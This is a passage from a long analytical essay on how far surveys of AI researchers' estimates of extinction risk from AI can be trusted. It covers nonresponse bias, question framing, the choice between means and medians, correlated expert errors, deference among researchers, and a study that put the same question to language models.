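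The comparison leaves out people who had thought just as little about the subject and didn't reply. If most of them find the idea too far-fetched to spend time on, their median could be well below 5%. The defence also makes it harder to cite the survey as expert opinion. If researchers who can barely remember discussing the subject give the same median as everyone else, the survey may be representative of AI researchers without being very informative about AI risk. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates and doesn't claim they are reliable forecasts.

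She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and some wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But there can't be many of them in the sample, because only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of such machines had been a particular interest of theirs. If the same share held in 2024 and all of these people gave at least 10%, leaving them out would lower the concerned share from 51% to 45%. This overcorrects, since some people with that interest don't work on safety, and those who do are still AI researchers.

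Other people refuse because they disapprove of the research. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could say why they had declined. Twelve people used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including "long-term" risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace thinks such refusals could account for at most about a tenth of non-respondents. If they did, and if every refuser would have said less than 10%, the true share answering 10% or more would be 46% instead of 51%.

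Making all three corrections together, with the worst assumption for each, brings the concerned share down to about 35%. This means removing everyone with a particular interest in the subject, adding back those who looked at the survey and left, and assuming that a tenth of non-respondents refused on principle. The method used in the table then gives a median of a little over 5%. So Grace's claim that the typical researcher who publishes at these venues puts the risk at 5% or more holds up fairly well against the biases she can measure. The 10% median from 2024 doesn't, because any one of the three corrections pushes the concerned share below half.

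Demographic differences had a smaller effect, and not always in the direction that critics expect. Korzekwa, who co-wrote the journal paper on the 2023 survey with Grace and others, reports that most groups responded at similar rates, with two main exceptions. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and had higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for their underrepresentation would raise the published figure, though probably not by much. If half of the researchers invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents. Even if the share of concerned people were 15 points higher among them than among everyone else, the overall share would be only about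 one point too low.

Men responded about 1.6 times as often as women, which is also a useful comparison for the table of response ratios. A ratio of 2.4 between concerned and unconcerned researchers would be considerably larger, though not absurd, since people's opinions about a topic may affect their willingness to answer questions on it more than their sex does. A ratio of 9 is very hard to believe when the invitation didn't mention risk.

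### Asking the people who stayed silent

The largest remaining uncertainty is about researchers who skipped the survey because they weren't interested, rather than out of hostility. The obvious way to find out what they think is to ask them again, which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried in an earlier survey of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They had reason to worry about who was missing, because Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, had refused to take part. He thought that the questionnaire was biased and that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

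Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their four groups and urged them by personal email to answer, and three did. Their dates for human-level AI were, if anything, earlier than those of their groups, so the check didn't support the idea that non-respondents expected it later. But three answers are too few to settle much, and people who reply to a second email may just have been busy the first time. Dreyfus declined to take part, and a survey can't easily include someone who rejects its premise. The check was also about when human-level AI would arrive, so it offers only indirect evidence about estimates of danger.

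A larger version would be much more useful. Grace suggests paying some respondents far more than the usual $50 and estimating the effect on the answers. She estimates that paying about 2,000 people $50 each would cost $100,000. The same sum would pay $500 each to 200 people chosen at random from those who had ignored the ordinary invitation. If nearly all of them accepted, the share giving 10% or more would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish 30% from 51%. A result near 50% would mostly refute the critics' objection, while one near 25% would mean that the true median is probably below 5%.

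### Researchers who were never invited

Some experts are missing from ESPAI because they were never invited, so reminders and higher payments can't help. AI Impacts finds people through their publications, and frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, have been publishing less at the six venues. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts considers these companies' researchers probably underrepresented for this reason.

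The few interviews available suggest that surveys would find more concern about AI if they included more researchers from frontier companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. People who doubt explosive growth will usually see less danger of losing control of AI. But the interviewees weren't a random sample of either group, and someone can expect fast progress without expecting a catastrophe.

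Even if frontier-company researchers held very different views, including them would hardly change the ESPAI result, because a median gives every respondent equal weight. If they should make up a tenth of the sample but are missing altogether, and 80% of them would give at least 10%, including them would raise the share of respondents who give at least 10% from 51% to 54%. The omission matters much more to readers who think that the people closest to the newest systems know things that others don't. Those readers would want the company researchers' answers reported separately, but a survey of published authors includes too few of them for that.

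*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeats AI Impacts' warning that optimists about the field may be overrepresented. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers estimates of risk. Optimists may expect powerful AI sooner and so see more danger, or they may expect technical problems, including safety problems, to be solved and so see less.

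### Samples recruited in other ways

If ESPAI's figures came mainly from how it recruited respondents, a sample recruited differently should give different answers. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers whose answers are compatible with ESPAI's, despite an apparent conflict. Only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, but a researcher can put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about things that are almost certain to happen. ESPAI's own respondents showed a similar pattern in 2024, when 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly set goals.

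The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sounded much more alarmed. It was a Delphi study, in which panel members give anonymous ratings, see how the others reasoned and then revise their answers. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran it in three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. They considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons and cyberattacks, and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if business continued as usual.

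"Catastrophic" included far smaller harms for this panel than in ESPAI. An event counted if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is about $12 for each person alive. Experts could give 15% to a cyberattack that expensive and 0.1% to human extinction without contradicting themselves, so the panel's answers can't confirm ESPAI's 10%, even though the two numbers are similar.

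Recruitment also makes the panel weaker evidence about what AI experts in general believe. AI Impacts starts from a list of authors, so it can compare those who answered with those who didn't. A panel that includes volunteers has no such list, so nobody can calculate a meaningful response rate for it. Rating 24 risks over three rounds is much more work than filling in one questionnaire, and people who think AI risks are overblown have little reason to volunteer for it. The panel is probably closer to the specialists who choose to work on AI risk than to the authors on AI Impacts' list.

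The panel lowered every estimate when asked to assume cost-effective safeguards, but five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. Without those safeguards, the panel's answers imply a high chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one by the end of 2030 would be 85%. They aren't independent, since the same disaster could come under several headings, such as dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. If they overlapped completely, the chance would be 10%.

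Some of these forecasts can be checked within a few years, unlike answers to ESPAI's questions about extinction. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion would be hard to miss, although people might argue over how much of it AI had caused. The definition also covers civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, which will be harder to judge, and the experts who gave the warning may well disagree in 2030 about whether it has happened.

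## How questions are asked and answers combined

Even if every AI researcher answered every survey, the published probability would still depend on how the question was worded and how thousands of answers were combined into one number. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or answer format rather than by what it asks. If similar people answer two forms of the same question differently, at least one form must be giving a wrong result, but the comparison doesn't show which.

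### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The most extreme example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with specialists and superforecasters. The institute also put some of the questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 2% for AI causing human extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, according to an interview with the institute's research director, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

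The institute then went back to the same people and showed them the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000). This time people answered in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, or about 13 log-odds units. By comparison, even the crudest model of who enters the field of AI risk produced a bias of only about three units.

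AI's share of the total danger hardly changed, going from two fifths to half. The respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea how likely any of them is.

Karger thinks people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a *New York Times* podcast that she was optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI, and then put the chance at about 15%. If he is right, ordinary questions make estimates too high, because people who mean "very unlikely" answer with a few percent.

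The examples may also have made the answers too low. In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. If people do this, whoever writes the list largely determines the result. But asking for a percentage may also suggest an answer, since it brings to mind the whole numbers from 0 to 100.

The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell which mattered more. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader thought the format alone would have a large effect, because 0.1% feels low and "1 in a thousand" feels high. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test that would show some people rare events as percentages, such as lightning at 0.0003%, and others common events as "1 in X", such as rolling a five with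 a die.

### Does the result apply to AI researchers?

Grace gives several reasons for not using this result to dismiss ESPAI's estimates. As far as she knows, the effect has been observed only once. Even if others replicated it, they would still have to show that the "1 in X" answers are more reliable than ordinary ones. She is right that a lower estimate isn't necessarily more careful. Someone who gives extinction a 1 in 30 million chance, and powerful AI an even chance of arriving this century, has to be 99.99999% sure that such AI won't kill everyone, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence.

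Grace also doubts that the median of 5% could come from people rounding up near-zero estimates. Someone who believes 0.0001% and thinks they should enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they meant what they wrote while those who wrote 5% meant almost zero. She accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

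Rounding can't be the full explanation, because the Prolific respondents' median for extinction from any cause was also 5% and still fell sharply. We can't tell from the medians who changed their answers. The medians would be the same if the less worried half of the sample had switched to 1 in 15 million and nearly everyone else had kept their original answers. The same people answered both times, so the institute could check by comparing each person's two answers.

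Grace also points out that ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. She argues that if seeing examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, these respondents should have come across such examples and lowered theirs. This is only moderately reassuring, since people who are already worried probably spend more time thinking about the subject.

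*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says that an effect similar to the one in the Prolific respondents, whom it describes as college graduates, might apply to AI researchers to some extent, though their quantitative training might reduce it. When Karger gave his interview, the institute hadn't yet tried the experiment on specialists or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be far smaller than six orders of magnitude and still transform the debate, for example if the format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only a thousand.

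The experiment shows that the public's estimates are extremely unstable. It doesn't show that 2% is too high. The size of the effect among specialists is still unknown, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust anyone's choice between 0.1% and 0.0001%.

### Why errors push small probabilities up

Probabilities can't go below zero, so someone whose considered estimate is 0.1% can err downwards by at most 0.1 percentage points, but upwards by almost 100. Mistakes therefore don't cancel when we average small probabilities.

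Suppose that a share *e* of respondents misread the question or answer at random, and that their answers average 50%. Everyone else gives the considered estimate *p*. The mean is then:

**mean = p + e × (50% − p)**

The table shows the result if 4% of people answer at random.

| Considered estimate | Mean with 4% random answers | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | +3.1 |
| 1% | 3.0% | +1.1 |
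| 5% | 6.8% | +0.3 |
| 10% | 11.6% | +0.2 |
| 90% | 88.4% | −0.2 |

If four people in a hundred answer carelessly, giving random numbers, they can raise the mean estimate of a risk from one in a thousand to one in fifty, but they hardly change a mean of 10%. They lower a mean that is above 50%. The median moves much less, because four random answers shift the middle of the list by only a place or two.

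Careful people produce the same bias if their estimates are noisy. If a group's estimates scatter evenly around 0.1% in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 2 units, half are below 0.1% and half above. But the mean is about 0.6%, because upward errors raise it far more than downward errors can lower it.

Asking people about a very unlikely event may raise their estimate of its probability. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, says people usually treat such events as impossible but give them too much weight once asked about them. This would make survey answers too high and everyday attitudes too low. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, expects people to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they almost never think about events as rare as 0.000001%.

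The institute planned to study how well forecasters handle such numbers by checking whether their answers contradict each other and by testing them in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. It was also considering questions that ask only for a comparison, such as whether a disaster is more or less likely than being struck by lightning. Pinsent suggested first asking for the order of magnitude, for example whether the chance is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down.

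### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Different ways of combining the same answers can give very different estimates. Suppose 95 people put the risk at 0.1% and five put it at 50%. The mean is about 2.6%, and the median is 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds averages everyone's log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. The 95 people have log-odds of −6.91 and the other five have log-odds of 0, so the average is −6.56, which converts to about 0.14%.

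The median is the best summary of what a typical respondent believes. It would be the same whether the five worried people had said 5% or 99%. This protects it from joke answers, but it also means the median doesn't reflect how worried the minority is.

The mean suits a decision-maker who can't tell which respondent is right. If five of a hundred respondents put the risk at 50%, and each of the hundred is equally likely to be right, there is a 5% chance that the risk is 50%. That chance alone adds 2.5 percentage points to the mean, which a government deciding whether to pay for precautions shouldn't ignore. But if the five misread the question, the mean is 26 times too high.

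The geometric mean of odds is best when people are estimating the same thing from much the same evidence and their differences are mostly noise. Errors that are symmetric in log-odds then cancel. But if the five worried people know something the others don't, this method nearly discards their knowledge. It also breaks down when someone answers 0%, which has log-odds of minus infinity, so the analyst has to drop or replace the zeros. If ten people in a hundred answer 0%, replacing those answers with 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10,000 lowers the result by a factor of about three.

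Reporting the mean instead of the median raises the headline estimate when most people give low numbers and a minority gives high ones, which is the usual pattern in estimates of AI risk. The main extinction question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16%, a difference of 1.3 log-odds units, and AI Impacts could have led with either. The 100-year version of the question had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. AI researchers therefore look about 13 times as worried as superforecasters if we compare medians, and 38 times as worried if we carelessly compare the researchers' mean with the superforecasters' median.

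### Which disaster the question covers

Even the medians being compared are estimates of different events. The XPT question was about extinction alone, while AI Impacts also counted similarly severe disempowerment. The broader event must be at least as likely as the narrower one, but we can't tell from ESPAI how much of the probability belongs to each. Grace sees some evidence that extinction accounts for a small part. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written answers, and in her experience AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than extinction. If extinction accounts for a third, a researcher who answers 10% puts it at 3.3%, and a newspaper that reports the 10% as the chance of extinction overstates that researcher's estimate by 1.2 log-odds units.

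People may also picture something less than extinction when they answer a question about it. The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris, calculated that this would require 99.99994% of the population to die. He guessed that many forecasters are picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. If he is right, their answers are too high for the question as written.

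The word "catastrophe" is even looser. In the XPT it meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. The AI specialists there put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 12%, compared with 3% for extinction. The Delphi panel's threshold was much lower, and financial losses alone could meet it. Counting financial losses as well as deaths can only raise the probability of a catastrophe, and the financial test is probably much easier to meet.

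### Four answers from one survey

The 2023 ESPAI shows how much wording matters when the sample stays the same. Besides the three extinction questions, which it assigned at random, AI Impacts repeated its 2016 question about the long-run impact of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It calls this high-level machine intelligence, and it told respondents to assume that it will exist. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

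| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

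The first and third rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the difference between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey had the same medians and a slightly larger difference in means, 20.5% against 15.7%. Either people overestimated the risk when the question named the mechanism, or they underestimated it when the question didn't, because they failed to think of that mechanism.

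The deadline in the second row had little effect. The median stayed the same, and the mean fell by less than two percentage points. Perhaps researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or paid little attention to the deadline.

The low mean in the last row is more surprising. That question assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and "extremely bad" sounds at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. Both should have raised the answers. But respondents also had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, which probably reminded them to leave some probability for the better ones. If the format explains the difference, it lowered the mean by at least 0.5 log-odds units compared with any of the other three questions.

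### Unpacking

Unpacking means replacing a general description of an event with a list of specific ways it could happen. People tend to give the parts a higher total probability than they gave the whole, because each item reminds them of something they had overlooked. They also tend to give every item at least some minimum probability. For example, someone might put the chance of human extinction from all causes at 1%. If they are then asked separately about AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, natural pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and give each 1% because they are reluctant to go lower, the total is about 6%.

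The high estimate for losing control of AI fits this pattern, since naming one cause made it seem more likely than the whole category. The low estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes may be the same effect in reverse, because that question listed the alternatives to disaster. Estimates therefore tend to rise when a question lists causes of catastrophe and fall when it lists ways things could turn out well. A question that lists neither is also biased, because people then rely on whatever comes to mind, and most people who read about AI have come across more detailed stories of disaster than of survival.

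Superforecasters may be less prone to this. In the XPT, their median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, according to figures quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. These add up to about 0.46%, below their median of 1% for all causes. This is weak evidence, because medians don't have to add up even when every forecaster is consistent, and the total also includes other causes.

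The Delphi panel's separate ratings of 24 risks could easily have been inflated in this way. An organiser could test for this by asking a random half of such a panel only for the chance of any AI catastrophe, and the other half for the chance of each risk and then the overall chance. Pinsent suggests a check for individuals. If someone gives 1% to extinction from biological causes and 0.8% to natural pandemics, the questioner points out that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk and offers a chance to revise.

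### Two dates for nearly the same event

Framing also affects estimates of when dangerous AI could arrive. AI Impacts asked when two milestones would be feasible, regardless of adoption: high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. The dates should be close, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

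*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations for the difference. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind, which would be another case of unpacking. Some people may also have thought that occupations involve physical work in a way that tasks don't, or have answered about when AI would be adopted, despite the instructions.

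The answer format also affected the estimates. Half of the respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by fixed dates, and the other half gave the dates by which it would reach fixed probabilities. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second group's. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

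These effects make estimates of timing unstable but don't show whether those estimates are too early or too late. They could also affect estimates of risk by a given date. Suppose someone expects an AI catastrophe only after machines can do everything people do. They will see more danger before 2100 if they have 2047 in mind than if they have 2116 in mind, the later date coming from the same people's forecasts of full automation, which make it less likely than not by the end of the century.

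### When a vote share is reported as a probability

A survey's organisers can also change the meaning of a number after people have answered, as happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute has used LEAP to survey specialists, superforecasters and the public repeatedly since 2025. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario most closely matched reality.

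The average specialist's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. Readers pointed out two mistakes. Reality can match the rapid scenario better than the other two without matching it completely, so the chance that it is the best match is higher than the chance that it happens. More importantly, the panelists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

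In LEAP, too, the probability a panelist gives to rapid progress can differ widely from the vote share she predicts for the rapid scenario. One panelist might think rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Another might put the chance at 40%, and expect 55% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Both would predict a vote share of about 23%.

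The institute corrected its report and public summary to say that the average specialist expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The original wording may have made the panel's estimate of rapid progress look too high or too low, and we can't determine which from the vote shares alone. To find out, the institute would also have to ask panelists how likely they think the scenario is.

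## Shared arguments, deference and incentives

Even a survey of every AI researcher with perfectly worded questions could give a wrong answer, because researchers don't form their estimates independently. They read the same books, know which numbers their respected colleagues give, and can guess how employers, funders and journalists will react to their own. Any of these influences can push many estimates in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the resulting error.

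### Who looks for the arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that the case for AI risk may look stronger than it is even if every argument in it is sound. People who expect a disaster have a strong motive to work out how it could happen, and some are paid to do so. People who expect no disaster mostly turn to other things, and few funders will pay for years of work on why AI will be fine. The worried side therefore does more work and produces more arguments. A newcomer who reads everything and weighs each argument fairly will still come away too worried, because the collection is lopsided.

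Worried people enter the field, so they are overrepresented among those who give estimates. Sempere's mechanism would mislead even someone who started with no leaning either way.

To see how large this error could be, suppose that 20 considerations bear on the risk of catastrophe. Ten should each multiply the odds by 1.5, and the other ten should each divide them by 1.5. Someone who knew all 20 would end where she started, say at 2%. But if researchers have found eight of the alarming considerations and only three of the reassuring ones, a careful reader will multiply her odds by a net factor of 7.6 (1.5 five times over) and arrive at 13%. Her estimate is about two log-odds units too high, even though every argument she accepted was sound. She could correct for this if she knew that researchers had found 80% of the alarming considerations and 30% of the reassuring ones, but nobody can tell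 how many of each remain undiscovered.

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a related complaint from inside the field in 2020. He supported the growth of AI safety research, but told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that recommends such work, that the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny given the millions of dollars and many career changes they had inspired. The money was a small part of spending at the time by the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with donations and careers. According to EA Global's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), about 5% of the grants from the movement's leading funder went to risks from AI. But even a small budget is enough to skew the available arguments if the other side has almost no funding.

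Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of safety researchers, thinks worries about this kind of selection establish too little, because some selection affects every widespread claim. He points out that people probably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but they can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. He argues that when a question has had decades of debate and plenty of advocates on both sides, selection usually means that a reader has to spend a few more minutes searching for the missing arguments. He thinks the reader should then judge those arguments on their merits instead of retreating into uncertainty.

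Bensinger is right about any argument whose steps a reader can check, because an invalid step is invalid whoever funded the argument. He is also right where the counterarguments are already in print. For example, Katja Grace, who takes AI risk seriously, has published a long list of weak points in the basic case for it.

His remedy fails if the counterarguments don't exist yet. Working out why a particular route to catastrophe would fail might take years of experience with power grids or vaccine manufacture, and most people with that experience have never thought about AI taking over the world. The remedy also works badly when the case consists of many modest considerations, as in the example above, because the total then depends on how many of each kind people have found. Readers can directly examine the claim that AI systems with very different aims would all resist being switched off.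 But an overall probability of 5% or 50% also depends on dozens of judgments about companies, governments and engineering, and Sempere's objection is strong there. It is a reason to discount the total, but not to dismiss any particular argument.

A small poll of the American public suggests that leaving out counterarguments can affect whether people raise or lower their estimates of AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a poll in which people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument for the risk, and then estimated again. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in eighty. AI Impacts then removed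 the counterarguments for the main round of 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

So people moved one way or the other depending on whether they saw the opposing case, as Sempere's argument would predict. But the poll also casts doubt on how closely people were reading. One of the eleven "arguments" was a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and respondents rated it the third most compelling. The other ten match those in AI Impacts' paper. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* puts selected counterarguments beneath each argument. This is fairer than leaving counterarguments out, but the format has no place for reasons for optimism that don't answer one of the ten.

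Specialists read more carefully than that, but they may not change their minds much either. Dutilh Novaes (2023) cites evidence that people who hear arguments against their position often become more convinced of it. Levy (2026), in *When Should we Argue?*, thinks that political partisans do respond to arguments, but often by amounts too small to notice. If AI specialists are similar, reading one good reply will not undo the effect of ten years spent among alarming arguments.

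### Counting opinions that depend on each other

Averaging a hundred estimates cuts the typical chance error to a tenth only if people err independently, and people who share arguments don't. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two people's errors, so that ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If all the individual errors are equally large, the variance of the average of *n* estimates is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times the variance of a single one. For independent estimates the factor is just 1/*n*. The group is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent people:

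**effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this result to work by Leslie Kish in 1965. For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 30.7, so they count as about three independent experts.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
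| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people reply. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits "remarkably low". Their formula also gives how much one more correlated expert adds. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained the result geometrically and described that amount as "usually very little".

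This happens because each person's error has two parts, one that everybody shares and one of their own. Averaging shrinks only the second. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the shared part as staying constant as the number of experts grows. Suppose a typical individual error is 2 log-odds units and ρ is 0.3. The typical error of the average is then 1.22 units with ten experts, 1.11 with 100 and 1.10 with 1,000. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.2 with 100 experts.

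The formula assumes that the shared error is random, with the group too high on some questions and too low on others. Over many questions these errors would partly cancel. But there is only one question about human extinction, and on a single question an error that everyone shares is a bias. In the example it would typically be about one unit, enough to turn a well-supported 4% or 23% into a reported 10%. If the community also leans the same way on every question about AI, that adds a further error, which no number of respondents will reduce.

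A survey also cannot detect the shared part from its own results, because the spread of the answers reflects only how much people differ from each other. The 1,489 estimates in the 2024 ESPAI have a standard deviation of about 1.6 units, which gives their average a standard error of 0.04. For a figure of 10%, that means a range of 9.6% to 10.4%. This range describes how precisely the survey measured the opinion of people like its respondents, and that opinion could be wrong by any amount.

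Nobody knows ρ for estimates of AI risk, since measuring it would require many similar questions with known answers. Expert panels in other fields have answered such questions, and Cooke and Kallen tested whether the experts on those panels erred independently. They could reject independence in only about half of the cases, which they note is weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But the panels with more test questions tended to show clearer dependence, so some of the others may have had too few to reveal it.

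### Deference

Experts' estimates can also become correlated when experts adopt each other's conclusions. Suppose fifty researchers each privately think the risk is 3%. A colleague they all admire says 30%, and each of them moves halfway towards that figure in log-odds, to about 10%. This may be sensible for each of them, since the colleague might know something they don't. But a survey of the fifty would then show a median of about 10% and appear to confirm the colleague's alarm, even though only the colleague had independently reached a figure above 3%. If the colleague had said 0.3%, the median would have been about 1%, and the survey would have appeared to confirm that there was little to worry about.

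*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that when people can see each other's predictions, the predictions become more correlated and the crowd can become less accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* also says that social influence brings estimates together without improving them. Both cite the same 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, so they should not be counted as two separate findings.

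Deference probably affects surveys of AI researchers too. Anyone who answered ESPAI in 2023 could already have read that the 2022 median was 5%. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave that same figure, and some of them may have been repeating a number they had heard. A survey could reduce this problem by asking people for their estimate before considering other people's opinions and their estimate after. The second estimate is better for making one's own decisions, but analysts should average the first, because averaging the second counts the opinions of the most admired people many times over.

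Hearing what experts think doesn't always raise estimates. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising them. Respondents were told that experts give substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", to human extinction. The median respondent had started at 11%, and one reader suggested that people had moved towards the experts' lower number.

### What 241 language models agree on

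*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) shows how repetition can look like agreement. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's main extinction question, five times at each available reasoning setting. The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

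The models' answers have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the answers were independent, the standard error of their average would be 0.3 points, but Kauk warns that they are not. The models probably reflect an average of what people have written, including published expert surveys, and their developers' later training may have made them more alike. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities.

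The models' estimates didn't simply repeat the 2023 survey, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk also found two patterns that repetition doesn't obviously explain. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% for one at the most expensive end (0.7 log-odds units). Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the models' stated uncertainty.

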